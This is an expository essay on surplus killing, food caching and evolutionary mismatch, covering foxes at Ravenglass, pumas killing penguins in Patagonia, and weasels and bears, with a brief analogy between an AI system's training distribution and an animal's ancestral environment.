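# When animals, people and AI systems acquire more than they need

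## What does it mean for acquisition to outrun need?

Animals spend much of their lives acquiring things, especially food, and they usually stop when they have roughly enough. Sometimes they acquire far more than they need. A fox that breaks into a henhouse may kill every bird and carry off only one, which zoologists call surplus killing. A caged rat with a full dish may carry pellet after pellet to a corner and leave most of the pile uneaten. A man may keep every day's newspaper for thirty years, until he can no longer reach his stove, and a psychiatrist may diagnose hoarding disorder.

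Acquiring more than is needed looks similar in animals, people and AI systems, but it may not come from one old instinct in all three. Shared vocabulary makes the cases easier to confuse. The psychologist Preston (2011) points out in *Toward an interdisciplinary science of consumption* that researchers on animals and researchers on people both use the word "hoarding", with very different connotations. Zoologists use it for carrying food or objects to a store, which is often sensible, while psychiatrists use it for a pattern of acquiring things and failing to discard them. Whether the same mechanism lies behind both is an open question, and "more than it needs" is ambiguous unless we specify whose need is meant, and at what time.

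### Drives, triggers and satiation

A drive is a lasting disposition to seek or do a certain kind of thing, which internal states (hunger, hormones, fear) and outside cues (a smell, a movement) set off between them. The Dutch zoologist Tinbergen (1948), in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, described how the two combine. The example was a female stickleback, a small fish, deciding whether to spawn with a male. His red belly, his zigzag dance and her own readiness all push the same way, and she responds once the total passes a threshold. Tinbergen's diagram amounts to a sum:

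i + e₁ + e₂ + e₃ ≥ th

Here i is the internal motivation, each e is an outside stimulus, and th is the threshold. An earlier experimenter had lit the tank with red light to hide the male's red colour, found that females mated anyway, and concluded that the colour had no effect. Tinbergen answered that the remaining stimuli could pass the threshold without it. Experiments with less complete dummies showed that red mattered a great deal.

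If the sum is roughly right, a strong need can make up for a weak cue, and vice versa. A female stickleback that lives alone for long enough will lay her eggs without a male present. Tinbergen noted that the sight of food, lively company or an attractive table can raise a slight human appetite, so a strong enough cue can start a behaviour when there is little need. He also pictured the stimuli as pooling in a reservoir, but warned that this was only an analogy for what nerves do. The trade-off between need and cue does not depend on that analogy.

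Satiation is the drop in a behaviour after an animal has obtained or consumed enough of the behaviour's object. In Tinbergen's sum, satiation lowers i but doesn't change the external terms, so a sated animal may still act if the cue in front of it is strong. Satiation is also specific to a particular behaviour. A full stomach may stop an animal from eating without stopping it from hunting or storing food, and we can only find out by experiment whether this happens in a given species.

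Biologists distinguish between a behaviour's proximate causes, the mechanisms that produce it in the individual, and its ultimate causes, the reasons it spread in the population. Lloyd, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It*, hold that a full explanation needs both. A rat may carry a pellet because the pellet is small and the nest is near. Rats may have this tendency because ancestors that stored food survived more shortages. Both explanations can be true, and neither implies that the rat is thinking about a shortage.

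### Three yardsticks

The simplest way to measure excess is against current need, which is what the individual, or those it provides for, can use now. A vixen with six cubs needs more food than a vixen alone, so the number of hens a fox kills is little evidence of excess unless we also know how many animals it is feeding.

Current need is too strict a standard for animals that store food. Suppose a squirrel that has eaten its fill in October buries 500 acorns (the figures here are invented). It can use none of them today, so by current need all 500 are excess. But suppose also that winter will bring 100 days with nothing else to eat, that the squirrel needs three acorns a day, and that rot and thieves will take two-fifths of the store. The 300 acorns left are exactly enough, so the squirrel has buried the right number when measured against future need, meaning what the animal will probably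 use later. If the winter turns out mild and half the acorns stay in the ground, the squirrel still did not overshoot, because future need depends on what was likely when it buried them.

Then move the squirrel to a warm enclosure where a keeper fills the dish every morning. If it still buries acorns, it exceeds future need as well, at least for as long as the keeper keeps coming. What remains is past payoff: the average benefit that the disposition brought in the conditions that shaped it. For an animal those conditions are ancestral ones, and the average runs over all of them, good years and bad:

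past payoff = Σ pₖ (bₖ − cₖ)

Here pₖ is how often condition k occurred, bₖ is what the animal gained from the disposition in that condition, and cₖ is what it lost. A habit that wasted a little effort in four winters but prevented starvation in the fifth can have a large net benefit. Current and future need measure an amount of stuff, whereas past payoff measures a disposition, so a single act can serve neither current nor future need even though the disposition behind it has been very beneficial overall.

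Every case that follows must be judged by all three yardsticks. Storing more than is needed now, but no more than will be needed later, is ordinary provision. When acquisition exceeds both current and future need, and comes from a disposition that was beneficial in the past, it is what we would expect from an evolved drive that persists in surroundings it no longer suits. If nobody can show a past benefit, it becomes more plausible that the behavior is an accident of evolution, a side effect of another trait, or the result of a broken mechanism.

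### Why a drive does not simply follow need

Evolution can leave an animal burying acorns beside a full dish because animals don't calculate their fitness (roughly, their success in leaving descendants, with the offspring of relatives counting in part). The evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argue in *The Past Explains the Present* that natural selection shaped an animal's dispositions in response to past conditions, not the ones it meets today. Behaviour is adaptive now only to the extent that the present resembles the past in the ways that matter to the disposition.

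*The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), by the same two authors, gave the idea its best-known wording: organisms are "adaptation-executers" and not "fitness-maximizers". They illustrate it with a woman called Susan who salts her eggs. Asking how the salt increases Susan's fitness would probably get a strained answer. They would instead ask what mechanism produces the human taste for salt, and how that mechanism fitted the body's need for salt and its availability in the Pleistocene, the period of the ice ages. Some mechanisms do pursue goals, but these are immediate ones such as staying warm or protecting an infant. They think a goal like "have as many offspring as possible" is probably impossible to build into any computing system, including a brain.

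Not all biologists accepted this. Tooby and Cosmides quote Austin Hughes, who wrote in 1987 that it is methodologically weak to explain present behaviour by past advantages. Hughes argued that any biological explanation of widespread behaviour lies in what the behaviour contributes to fitness now. On his view, when an animal seems to take too much, biologists should look for a present benefit that everyone has missed, whereas Tooby and Cosmides hold that there may be none.

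Tooby and Cosmides have the stronger argument about causes, since a trait's present consequences cannot have produced it. Hughes's worry is still useful as a guide to how biologists should work. Past advantages are hard to check and easy to invent, and a biologist who turns to them too soon may miss a present use, such as food the animal intends to come back for. Tooby and Cosmides themselves accept that treating animals as if they maximized fitness can help biologists think, as long as nobody takes it literally.

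### Evolutionary mismatch

Biologists speak of evolutionary mismatch when a trait that was beneficial in ancestral conditions does harm, or no good, in new ones. Lloyd and colleagues define it in terms of a trait (T), the environment in which it evolved (E1) and a different environment (E2) in which it does damage. Their definition is wider than the usual one because the trait may have been neutral in E1, but narrower because a trait that is harmless in E2 does not count. A drive that does no good usually wastes some time and energy, but researchers have to show that it does.

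To show that a drive overshoots because of a mismatch, researchers have to establish the old conditions, the new ones, the cue that now misleads the animal, and the harm that follows. One case that Lloyd and colleagues describe meets all four requirements. Flying aquatic insects look for water to lay eggs in, and often settle on solar panels, where the eggs die. Gábor Horváth and colleagues suspected that the insects find water by the polarized light it reflects. They measured the light from panels and from water, and gave several species a choice. The panels reflected polarized light more strongly than water did, and the insects preferred the panels and carried out their full egg-laying behaviour on them. Adding white, non-polarizing borders made the panels 10 to 26 times less attractive to the insects. This last result makes the case strong, because changing the supposed cue changed the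 behaviour.

The panels are also an example of a supernormal stimulus, an exaggerated version of a natural cue that draws a stronger response than the real thing. The idea comes from Tinbergen's work. Herring gull chicks peck at a parent's bill to get food, and in experiments that Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck published in 1950, chicks pecked faster at a long, thin red rod with three white stripes near the tip than at a parent's bill. A later replication, *Tinbergen revisited*, points out that people often cite an earlier experiment, on the coloured patch of the bill, as proof that chicks prefer red, although in the original data a black patch drew more pecks. This correction does not affect the result with the striped rod. For acquisition, the rod result suggests that a response may not level off when a cue exceeds its natural strength, perhaps because animals never encountered such strong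 cues.

A supernormal stimulus is not always harmful. A chick that pecks a rod for a minute loses very little. Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002), in *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, call the harmful cases evolutionary traps. These arise when people suddenly change the environment so that a cue organisms use to make decisions no longer goes with a good outcome, and those that still follow it survive or breed less well. An ecological trap is an evolutionary trap that involves choice of habitat. Sea turtle hatchlings are a standard example of evolutionary traps more broadly. They find the sea by heading for the light it reflects, and the lamps of beach houses lead them inland to their deaths. In the worst cases, Robertson and Blumstein (2019) note, animals can come to prefer the option that harms them most.

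Human examples are rarely so clear. *Why consumers have everything but happiness* (Chang and Durante, 2022) gives the familiar example of sugar and fat. Both were scarce for most of human history, and a strong taste for them encouraged people to forage. The same taste now contributes to obesity, heart disease and diabetes. The new conditions and the harm are clear, but the claim about the old conditions is harder to test, because nobody can raise people without this taste and compare how they fare in the ancestral environment. Lloyd and colleagues suggest cautiously studying the few populations that still live largely on pre-agricultural diets. They also object to dismissing such hypotheses as "just-so stories" because they are untested, and argue that someone should test them instead.

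The old conditions can span more than one place or period. The philosophers Bourrat and Griffiths explain in *The Idea of Mismatch in Evolutionary Medicine* that researchers who model mismatch treat the ancestral environment as a weighted sum of all the environments that shaped the trait. Past payoff has to be averaged across environments in the same way.

They disagree with Lloyd and colleagues about what counts as harm. They argue that the working measure in evolutionary medicine is biological fitness, while Lloyd and colleagues also accept damage to well-being. The choice makes no difference for the solar panels, but it could decide the case of the man with the newspapers. If his rooms fill up when he is seventy, the hoard may wreck his life without changing how many children he has. It seems reasonable to count that as harm, as long as one says which measure one is using.

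Harm in a modern setting can also have causes other than mismatch. During the Second World War, a seven-month famine struck the Netherlands, and people who were in the womb at the time later had more diet-related disease. Lloyd and colleagues set out two explanations. Hunger may have disrupted normal development, or development may have worked as it evolved to, preparing the fetus for a lifetime of scarce food that never came. Excess acquisition could likewise come from a broken mechanism or from a sound one in the wrong environment, and we can't tell which from a pile of unused things alone.

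### Bundles of drives

"The drive" discussed so far is often several drives. A drive-bundle is a set of partly separate dispositions, each with its own triggers, with no single final goal above them. The digger wasp that Tinbergen studied hunts bees to feed its larvae, and each step of the hunt has its own trigger. The wasp searches by sight and ignores the smell of a hidden bee less than five centimetres away. Any moving object of about the right size makes it hover downwind. It leaps only when it smells a honeybee, and it will leap at a stick that carries the scent. It seizes the stick but does not sting it, because stinging requires a further sensation, probably touch. None of these steps requires the wasp to represent "food for the larvae".

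Separate links can also conflict. Tinbergen offered herring gulls a wooden egg that was normal in shape but intensely red. The shape prompted the gull to sit and the colour prompted it to peck, so it alternated between the two. An animal built like this can keep acquiring after it has stopped consuming without contradicting its aims, since it may have no overall aim.

Past payoff can come from training as well as from evolution. Engineers train an AI system to shape its behaviour, and the range of situations it meets during training is its training distribution. This range is comparable to an animal's ancestral conditions, because a disposition that earned reward in it may or may not suit the situations the system meets later.

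## When do predators kill more than they eat?

A fox in a henhouse finds many prey animals close together and unable to escape, which foxes seldom encounter in the wild. In a 1972 paper, *Surplus killing by carnivores*, the Dutch zoologist Hans Kruuk gave a name to predators killing more than they eat. His main cases were red foxes in a gull colony on the English coast and spotted hyenas in East Africa, where a group of 19 hyenas killed many Thomson's gazelles, a small antelope.

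Kruuk defined surplus killing narrowly, in a passage that Stuart's *The incidence of surplus killing by Panthera pardus and Felis caracal* quotes in full. A kill counts only if the prey is of a kind the predator usually eats, and if the killer, its offspring and the rest of its social group have free access to the carcass but eat none of it. This excludes a hen that a vixen carries to her cubs and a sheep that a wolf abandons because a farmer has arrived with a gun. Many later writers count any killing beyond what the predator needs at the time, which makes their totals larger.

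### Foxes among the gulls

Kruuk and Tinbergen studied black-headed gulls at Ravenglass, in the dunes of Cumberland, where they estimated that 10,000 to 15,000 pairs bred. The foxes came mostly at night, so they rarely saw a kill, but the bare sand preserved the tracks. Tinbergen and Kruuk (1960), in *Van den Vos Reinaerde*, describe a pattern they found repeatedly on the beach, where gulls slept. A trotting fox braked, turned sharply, walked slowly for a few metres, leapt and bit a gull dead. It dropped the bird almost at once and trotted on in the same direction. Sometimes several dead gulls lay along one trail, some tens of metres apart, each with the same set of prints beside it. Even in mid-April, before the gulls had eggs to sit on, a fox could kill nearly thirty in a night and leave them lying.

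The losses grew to 825 adults and 1,100 young in 1962, with 230 of the adults dying in one night, according to Southern's (1965) review of Kruuk's *Predators and Anti-predator Behaviour of the Black-headed Gull*. Tinbergen (1964), in *De Vos en zijn provisiekasten*, reports more than 270 adults dead on a pitch-dark night that year, probably the same night counted differently.

Darkness seems to have mattered a great deal. According to Wildlife Online's *Do foxes kill for fun?*, which summarises Kruuk's results, the mass killings happened on very dark or stormy nights, when the gulls stayed on their nests and researchers could pick one up without any protest. Over three years the foxes killed and abandoned nearly 1,500 adult gulls. They buried many eggs and later dug some of them up, so part of the apparent waste at Ravenglass was storage, but they buried fewer than 5% of the gulls they killed.

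Kruuk's explanation was that a carnivore that has eaten enough stops searching for and hunting prey, but will still kill an animal already within reach. In terms of Tinbergen's sum of hunger and external cues, an empty beach gives a sated fox almost no cues, while a sleeping gull one leap away may be a strong enough cue to trigger a kill with little or no hunger.

The beach tracks fit this quite well, since the fox hardly left its route for each bird. But the slow walk and the leap amount to a short stalk, so the line between hunting and killing is not sharp. Nobody knew how hungry these foxes were either, and a fox that left every gull uneaten could not have been sated by them. The Ravenglass evidence shows that a predator can keep killing without eating. To find out whether it would also kill after satiation, someone would have to watch it eat its fill and then offer it more prey.

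### Why a predator might lack a brake

Tinbergen later suggested why evolution might have left foxes this way, in a passage from *The Animal in its World* quoted by Wildlife Online. A fox may succeed as a hunter, even on good nights, only if it kills at once whenever it can, so any restraint in its reaction to moving prey within reach might make it fail.

This is an argument about past payoff, and a simple comparison makes it easier to examine. Suppose that a brake on killing when sated would spare a fox *n* useless kills a year, each costing *c* in effort and risk of injury. Suppose also that the brake would sometimes make the fox hesitate when it was hungry, and so lose it *m* meals a year, each worth *b*. Natural selection would favour the brake only if

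n × c > m × b

In most places *n* is tiny, because a sated fox is seldom among prey that stay put. A gull cannot do a fox much harm, so *c* is small too. On these assumptions, even a few lost meals would outweigh the savings. Tinbergen did not measure any of these quantities and presents this past benefit only as a possibility ("It is quite possible that..."), so it is plausible but nobody has demonstrated it.

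Satiation does stop the attack itself in some predators, so Kruuk's account cannot be a general law of predation. *The Killer Fly Hunger Games* describes tests in which researchers presented beads as targets to killer flies, which are small predatory insects. Sated flies ignored the beads, and flies became more likely to attack the more days they had spent in isolation. Killer flies eat one another, so a fly that attacks may itself be eaten. This makes *c* large enough for a brake on attacking to be worth having.

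### Why wild prey usually prevent it

Even if sated carnivores kill whatever is within reach, surplus killing is uncommon because prey animals flee, hide or fight back. The Ravenglass gulls did much to avoid foxes. No adult spent the night in the colony before late April, and in early spring the whole colony would suddenly fall silent, fly up and rush to the open beach, often for no visible reason. Tinbergen and Kruuk think these panics reflect a conflict between the gulls' need for some cover for their nests and their own safety, which is greatest on flat ground or water, where they can see a predator coming. According to Southern's summary of Kruuk's experiments, the gulls' responses ranged from simple escape through mobbing in groups to direct attack, depending on the predator and on whether it threatened adults or young.

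Ordinarily, the first kill alerts the other prey and they scatter. To make a second kill, the predator must search and approach again, and Kruuk thought that satiation suppresses these two steps. A predator can therefore seem to stop when it has had enough, even though nothing in it limits the killing itself.

Bad weather can remove this protection. The International Wolf Center's *What is surplus killing, and why do wolves do it?* cites a 1976 paper on two wolves in Sweden that killed 40 reindeer in two weeks. They killed eight of them on the night of 2 December 1973, when heavy snowfall left the reindeer little chance of escape. Judging from the tracks, the wolves attacked most of the reindeer without a chase.

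Defending a territory can even bring prey within a predator's reach. When Tinbergen and Kruuk cut open a number of the gulls that foxes had killed in 1960, they found that most were males, and many had torn tails or bitten-off legs. They concluded that the males had probably been diving at the fox to defend their territories, and that the fox had jumped up and caught them.

Zoologists and naturalists disagree about how much the prey's movement matters. According to Wildlife Online, hens flapping about in a coop repeatedly trigger the fox's attack until none is left moving. It mentions foxes that took a single bird while the rest sat quietly on shelves above, but those birds may have been spared because they were harder to reach. At Ravenglass, the gulls sat still on the worst nights, and the foxes killed them by the hundred. Panic may well add to the killing in a henhouse, but surplus killing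 can happen without it.

### Fences and unfamiliar predators

Fenced livestock cannot scatter, and records of attacks on them show how different predators respond. In 1986 Stuart published records of livestock killed by leopards and by caracals, a smaller cat, in Cape Province, South Africa. Most of the surplus killings took place in holding pens or against fences. Leopards killed two or more animals in 76 of 104 incidents (73%), with a maximum of 51 sheep and lambs in one incident. Caracals did so in 17 of 79 incidents (22%), with a maximum of 21 young goats.

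In 44 of the surplus killings, the leopard dragged one animal away, in one case for more than three kilometres, ate part of it, and left the others where they fell. By Kruuk's definition, the dragged animal is ordinary prey and only those left behind are surplus, at least if the leopard was free to come back for them. Stuart warns that leopards normally hide carcasses and return to them, but that hunting by people often disrupts this.

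Stuart relied on reports that conservation officials had confirmed, and a farmer is surely more likely to report 20 dead sheep than one, so the 73% may be too high for leopards in general. Biased reporting is a less obvious explanation for the gap between the two cats, since a farmer has reason to report kills by either. Perhaps a caracal has to work harder to kill a sheep, but whatever the reason, a fence does not produce the same result with every predator.

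Some prey have room to escape but do not use it, because their ancestors never met the predator. Short, Kinnear and Robley (2002), in *Surplus killing by introduced predators in Australia*, collected reports of foxes killing more native mammals and birds than they ate. Some dated from when foxes were spreading across the mainland, and others from later, when foxes reached islands that had been free of them. Elsewhere, surplus killing tends to coincide with unusual weather, seasons when many prey are born at once, or seasonal food storage. The Australian cases did not follow that pattern and did not seem rare. Short and colleagues concluded that the native animals lacked effective defences against an efficient hunter that was new to them, and suggested that surplus killing contributed to the rapid decline of many species.

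The evolutionary mismatch here is in the prey. The fox may have the same disposition in Europe, where alert prey keep it from showing. Short and colleagues found no examples of surplus killing by feral cats, although cats are also introduced predators in Australia. Surplus killing by dingoes, which arrived 3,500 to 4,000 years before foxes, was mostly of calves and sheep, and dingoes seem not to have had the same dire effect on native mammals. Short and colleagues attribute this partly to the dingo's different hunting style and sparse populations. This kind of killing may require naive prey, but it also depends on the kind of predator.

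Something similar happened on the coast of Namibia, where Cape fur seals used to breed mainly on islands. *Predatory and Foraging Behaviour of Brown Hyenas* (Wiesel, 2006) examines mainland colonies that the seals had founded within the previous sixty years or so, on beaches where brown hyenas had long scavenged. Most seals showed no defensive behaviour when a hyena approached, and hyenas hardly ever had to chase a pup. At one colony, 14% of hunts succeeded in November, when pups were scarce, and 47% in January, when pups were abundant. Elsewhere brown hyenas succeed in roughly 6 to 14% of hunts.

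Once a hyena had killed a pup, it usually went on killing or returned to one of its own kills. Across 84 mass kills at another colony, hyenas killed an average of 3.3 pups, far below the figures for foxes and gulls, and the number was no lower when mothers were guarding the pups. Easy prey nearby did not always set off an attack. Hyenas often broke off an approach even though few seals reacted, which surprised Wiesel. Hyenas are mainly scavengers and may be wary of live animals, particularly adult seals that outweigh them, or may find it hard to single out one pup in a crowd. Some of the approaches may not have been attempts to kill at all.

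### Pumas among the penguins

The largest recent cases come from Patagonia. Pumas began to return to the coast of southern Argentina after ranchers abandoned cattle farming there in 1990. They encountered Magellanic penguins, which had moved from nearby islands to the mainland when it had no land predators. Oxford Biology's *Are returning pumas putting Patagonian penguins at risk?* summarises a study, led by Melisa Lera, of the colony in Monte León National Park. Rangers and researchers counted carcasses there from 2007 to 2010, and the team estimated from these counts that pumas killed more than 7,000 adults over the four years. That is about 7.6% of the colony's roughly 93,000 adults, or a little under 2% a year.

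The pumas had not fully eaten most of these penguins. Lera takes this as a sign that the pumas killed more than they needed for food, and compares them to domestic cats, which may catch more birds than they eat when birds are easy to catch. Under Kruuk's stricter standard, a penguin is not surplus if even one mouthful has been eaten. The 7,000 is an estimate of all the adults killed, so the number of surplus kills by that standard must be lower.

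The team also modelled the colony's future and found that pumas alone were unlikely to wipe it out. The colony went extinct only when the researchers assumed both poor survival of young penguins and very few chicks per pair, and heavy predation then worsened the decline. If that is right, a puma that wastes penguins does little damage to its future food supply.

A second park, Islote Lobos, lies more than 1,000 km further north. Its penguins breed on small islets that low tide joins to the mainland twice a day, for three or four hours at a time. Hombre, Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Surplus Killing of Magellanic Penguins (Spheniscus magellanicus) by Puma (Puma concolor)*, report the following counts of dead penguins for the 2025–2026 breeding season:

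| Date of count | Islet | Adults | Chicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 October 2025 | La Pastosa | 185 | 0 |
| 21 October 2025 | Isla de los Pájaros | 190 | 0 |
| 22 January 2026 | La Pastosa | 262 | 41 |
| 24 January 2026 | La Pastosa | 61 | 17 |
| 28 January 2026 | La Pastosa | 38 | 1 |
| 5–6 February 2026 | Isla de los Pájaros | 151 | 15 |

The total is at least 961 (887 adults and 74 chicks). The adults are 3.52% of the park's breeding population, so Islote Lobos lost a larger share of its adults in one season than Monte León lost in an average year. The true loss was probably greater, because the count excludes chicks that died after losing their parents.

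Researchers and park staff saw no dead penguins when they visited the islet of La Pastosa on 18 October. Two days later they found about 185, with fresh puma tracks leading in from the shore. The birds had deep neck bites and some were missing their heads, but the bodies were otherwise intact. On Isla de los Pájaros, some breeding pairs had died together, and elsewhere a surviving adult stayed beside its dead mate, so these penguins evidently did not scatter as gulls do.

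The wounds, tracks, droppings and later sightings of a puma all suggest that a puma killed the penguins, though no one saw a kill and the researchers did no necropsies. The grey foxes that live on the islets are unlikely to kill adult penguins in such numbers.

Kruuk's explanation concerns predators that have eaten enough, and the puma that rangers saw clearly had not. In January they watched the adult walking through the colony and resting among the nests, badly emaciated and with an open fracture in its left hind leg. In February they saw the same animal leaving the other islet. If it did the killing, satiation cannot be the reason it left hundreds of penguins uneaten.

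Hombre and colleagues suspect that more than one puma was involved, given the injured puma's condition and the scale of the killing. The tracks seemed to differ in size, but nobody measured them systematically. A healthy puma may have killed most of the penguins, and the injured one may have come because penguins don't need to be chased. Stuart recorded a faintly similar case, in which one or more leopards killed 23 hens and then 25 more on the same farm within a few days. The killing stopped after someone trapped a young male leopard in poor condition. Both cases suggest that weak predators may turn to helpless prey, but they don't explain why a starving predator would leave so much of it uneaten.

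A second difficulty is that Kruuk's explanation covers what a predator does once prey is within reach, but not why a puma goes to an islet in one year and stays away in another. In earlier seasons the penguins were there and the tides gave pumas the same access to the islets. During 2024–2025 rangers found puma tracks and resting places in the area, yet the researchers recorded only four dead adults, all uneaten. The trigger for the following season's killings is unknown, and the researchers have no data on whether other prey had become scarce by then, whether there were more pumas, or whether access had changed in some unusual way.

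### Tests with rodents

Experiments can show that a predator has stopped eating, which the field cases do not. The best evidence comes from grasshopper mice, which hunt insects and scorpions. *Killing behaviors in rodents* (d'Isa, Bebas and colleagues, 2026) reviews tests in which the mice killed all 25 crickets offered to them at once. When they were offered 40 in sequence, they also killed every one but ate only the first six or seven.

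The crickets came one after another, so a panicking crowd could not have kept the mouse killing. It had stopped eating by about the eighth cricket and still killed more than thirty others. This is good evidence that satiation can stop eating without stopping killing, and work on the brain circuits for hunting can test this more directly. But it supports only half of Kruuk's explanation. The experimenters brought the prey to the mouse, so the experiment does not show whether a sated mouse would have searched for a cricket.

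According to the same review, omnivorous rodents do not show surplus killing, although many of them readily kill insects. This is roughly what we would expect from Tinbergen's argument, since an animal that can eat seeds instead loses less if it sometimes hesitates to attack a cricket. But grasshopper mice differ from other rodents in many ways besides diet, and comparing groups of species cannot show which difference explains the surplus killing.

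Evolution can change how readily a rodent attacks. In another experiment that d'Isa and colleagues describe, researchers bred bank voles for speed in catching crickets. About 20% of unselected voles attacked a cricket, compared with about 70% after 13 generations of selection, even though the voles tested had never met a cricket before. The result was the same in four separately bred lines. The experiment didn't test what voles do after a full meal, but it shows that they inherit differences in readiness to attack that selection can act on.

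Panteleeva, Reznikova and Vygonyailova (2013), in *Quantity judgments in the context of risk/reward decision making*, put striped field mice, which are omnivorous, one at a time into a round arena 40 cm across with 10 to 60 red wood ants. The mice had enough food in their home cages and were not hungry. With 30 or more ants in the arena, they killed significantly more ants than they ate.

Wood ants bite and spray acid, however, and the mice jumped, shook their legs or froze more often as the number of ants rose. Panteleeva and colleagues suggest that the extra killing may have been self-defence. Another experiment supports this explanation. When mice could choose between two transparent tunnels with different numbers of ants inside, such as 5 and 30, they tended to enter the one with fewer, whereas an animal with an urge to kill as many as possible would be expected to enter the one with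 more. In the crowded arena, the mice began to collect and eat the dead ants only after they had reduced the number of live ones. Some mice then ate all 40 within a five-minute trial, so a count of the dead ants a few minutes earlier would have wrongly suggested a surplus.

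## Is surplus killing waste, or food storage cut short?

The field mice that went back and ate their dead ants cast doubt on other counts of uneaten prey, since the predator may not have finished eating. Zoologists explain killing beyond immediate hunger in two main ways. One is that the extra kills are useful, because a predator can kill while it is easy and then store the meat, feed it to its family, or eat only the richest parts. The other is that the extra kills are a by-product of a strong readiness to attack. Natural selection favoured this readiness because food was usually scarce, but it leads predators to kill more than they need when prey is plentiful.

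Storing food, or caching, lets an animal benefit later from a short-lived surplus and keep some of it from rivals, as *Prey Hoisting Frequency by Leopards (Panthera pardus) is Associated With Kleptoparasitism* explains. Caching is also risky, because the food may rot or be stolen, or the animal may forget it, as *Fox Squirrels Match Food Assessment and Cache Effort to Value and Scarcity* points out.

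### Weasels in winter

The best evidence for storage comes from the weasel, the smallest carnivore. In 1985 Oksanen, Oksanen and Fretwell proposed that small predators kill and store more than they need because larger, more aggressive predators compete for the same prey. By killing early, a small predator secures a share of food that it can't defend. They expected this mainly where prey is abundant and the climate is cold or dry, and supposed that most of the stored food goes to waste.

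Jędrzejewska and Jędrzejewski (1989), in *Seasonal Surplus Killing as Hunting Strategy of the Weasel Mustela nivalis*, objected that this model applies to predators without territories, whereas weasels defend territories whenever rodents are common enough. They thought winter was the main reason for surplus killing. A weasel's long, thin body loses heat quickly, so in cold weather it needs more food and hunting is more dangerous. In later fieldwork, Jędrzejewski and colleagues found that weasels went out once or twice a day in winter, for an hour or two at a time, but three or four times a day in summer.

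Fewer hunts mean that each hunt has to bring in more:

N = C / T

Here C is how much a weasel eats per day, T is the fraction of days on which it hunts, and N is how much it must catch on each hunting day to break even. In trials by Jędrzejewska and Jędrzejewski, a weasel in the warmest conditions ate about 30 grams of vole a day and hunted on 93% of days, so it needed to catch about 33 grams per hunting day. In the coldest conditions it ate about 36 grams a day and hunted on 62% of days, so it needed about 58 grams. They expected weasels to catch more than this in winter, because a weasel that only breaks even has no reserve when the weather suddenly worsens.

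To test this, they put eight wild-caught weasels, one at a time, into outdoor enclosures of 50 square metres in eastern Poland. Each enclosure held between 14 and 51 live rodents, mostly bank voles, which is far denser than in nature. They ran 19 trials of 6 to 25 days and counted the prey in the weasel's nest box every morning. Leaving out the two trials in which the weasel died, the results were:

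| Mean temperature of the day | Voles killed per day (average) | Most voles killed in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Above 5 °C | 1.8 | 5 |
| −5 °C to 5 °C | 2.78 | 12 |
| Below −5 °C | 0.57 | 3 |

On warm days the weasels killed about as much as they ate. On cool days they killed nearly 1.7 times as much as they ate, and stored 6 to 14 days' worth of food. On the coldest days they mostly stayed in and ate what they had stored. There were more than enough voles in every season, and weasels that had more voles to hunt did not kill more, so abundance alone cannot explain the winter surplus. Daylight and ground cover also change with the season, and nobody varied the temperature separately, so cold may not be the cue.

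In some trials the researchers left the weasel in its enclosure for several days after it had killed the last vole. In the cold seasons it could live for many days on its cache alone, but in warmer months cached voles soon rotted and the weasels usually ignored them. Two weasels met a sudden hard frost in the first days of a winter trial, when their caches were almost empty. They had to keep going out to hunt, caught only one or two voles a day, lost weight and died. Jędrzejewska and Jędrzejewski take this as a sign of how much a cache matters, but concede that the cold might have killed both animals anyway.

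The weasels preferred their newest kills and often ate only the heads and forequarters, so when prey stayed abundant, some older food was likely to go uneaten. Like the squirrel's leftover acorns, this waste is compatible with storage.

Jędrzejewska and Jędrzejewski distinguish this seasonal killing from "hen house syndrome", in which a predator attacks repeatedly because live prey is constantly in view in a small space. They cite experiments by Ternovski, who put weasels, stoats and polecats into enclosures of 20 to 30 square metres with many prey animals. The predators often killed the most prey on the first day, and the continuous killing stopped after a day or two. To avoid this effect, the Polish team fed its weasels live rodents before the trials. A fox that gets into a henhouse only once would not have time to get used to having so much prey in view.

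### Sharing the catch and eating the best parts

A predator may also kill to feed others. *Fishing behavior in the red fox* (Tobajas and Díaz‐Ruiz, 2022) describes a male fox at a Spanish reservoir in March 2016, when carp were spawning in the shallows. In about an hour and a half, the fox caught ten carp of around a kilogram each in twelve attempts. It carried each fish 20 to 30 metres from the water and left, hid or buried it. After 52 minutes, a vixen came out of the scrub and carried off a large carp, and the male did not interfere.

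Tobajas and Díaz‐Ruiz think the fox was providing for a mate and cubs, since it was the breeding season. But they saw no cubs, and the vixen, probably his mate, took only one of the ten fish. The male sometimes seemed to eat small pieces, perhaps eggs from the female carp. The observation ended when he noticed the researchers and left. He treated some of the other fish as food stores, but how the rest were used is a guess.

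Bears that fish for salmon are the best-documented case of selective eating. *Selective consumption of sockeye salmon by brown bears* (Lincoln, 2019) analysed 21 years of daily counts at Hansen Creek, an Alaskan stream about ten centimetres deep. Bears left 21% of the 67,234 salmon they killed completely uneaten.

Lincoln set out in advance what each explanation would predict. If the bears killed to no purpose, the discarded fish should be a random sample, or the share discarded should depend only on how many salmon were in the stream that day. If the bears were trying to get as much energy as possible, they should also discard the poorest fish. Salmon lose nearly all their fat between entering fresh water and dying, and females also lose their eggs, so their food value falls quickly.

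The bears did discard more fish when salmon were abundant, but they were also more likely to discard a fish if it was male, small or had been in the stream longer. Statistical models that included these traits fitted the data far better than models based on abundance or chance, even when Lincoln looked only at the days with the most salmon. The bears were also selective about which parts they ate. The chance that a bear ate a female salmon's belly, which holds the eggs, fell from 51% to 18% after her first two days in the stream.

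These results explain which dead salmon a bear eats better than they explain why it killed the others. A bear that killed every fish within reach and ate only the good ones would leave much the same carcasses. Lincoln suggests that a bear may need to catch a fish to judge it, and cites an earlier observer who saw bears apparently deciding with the salmon already in their mouths. But Lincoln also notes that in such shallow water bears can probably recognise fish close to death by sight. Killing a fish to inspect it makes most sense for recent arrivals, whose condition is harder to see.

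### A disposition shaped by scarcity

In *Superfluous killing in spiders*, Maupin and Riechert (2001) tested the by-product explanation using desert spiders (*Agelenopsis aperta*) from places where prey was scarce and places where it was plentiful. They offered the spiders more prey than they would eat. A spider typically ate one or two of its catches completely and partly ate or abandoned the rest.

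Spiders from a genetically isolated population in a rich habitat caught fewer prey than spiders from poor habitats and finished them more often. Only one of these spiders left any prey completely uneaten, whereas spiders from poor habitats left many catches untouched. Spiders from a second rich-habitat population, which interbred with outsiders, varied the most in how they fed.

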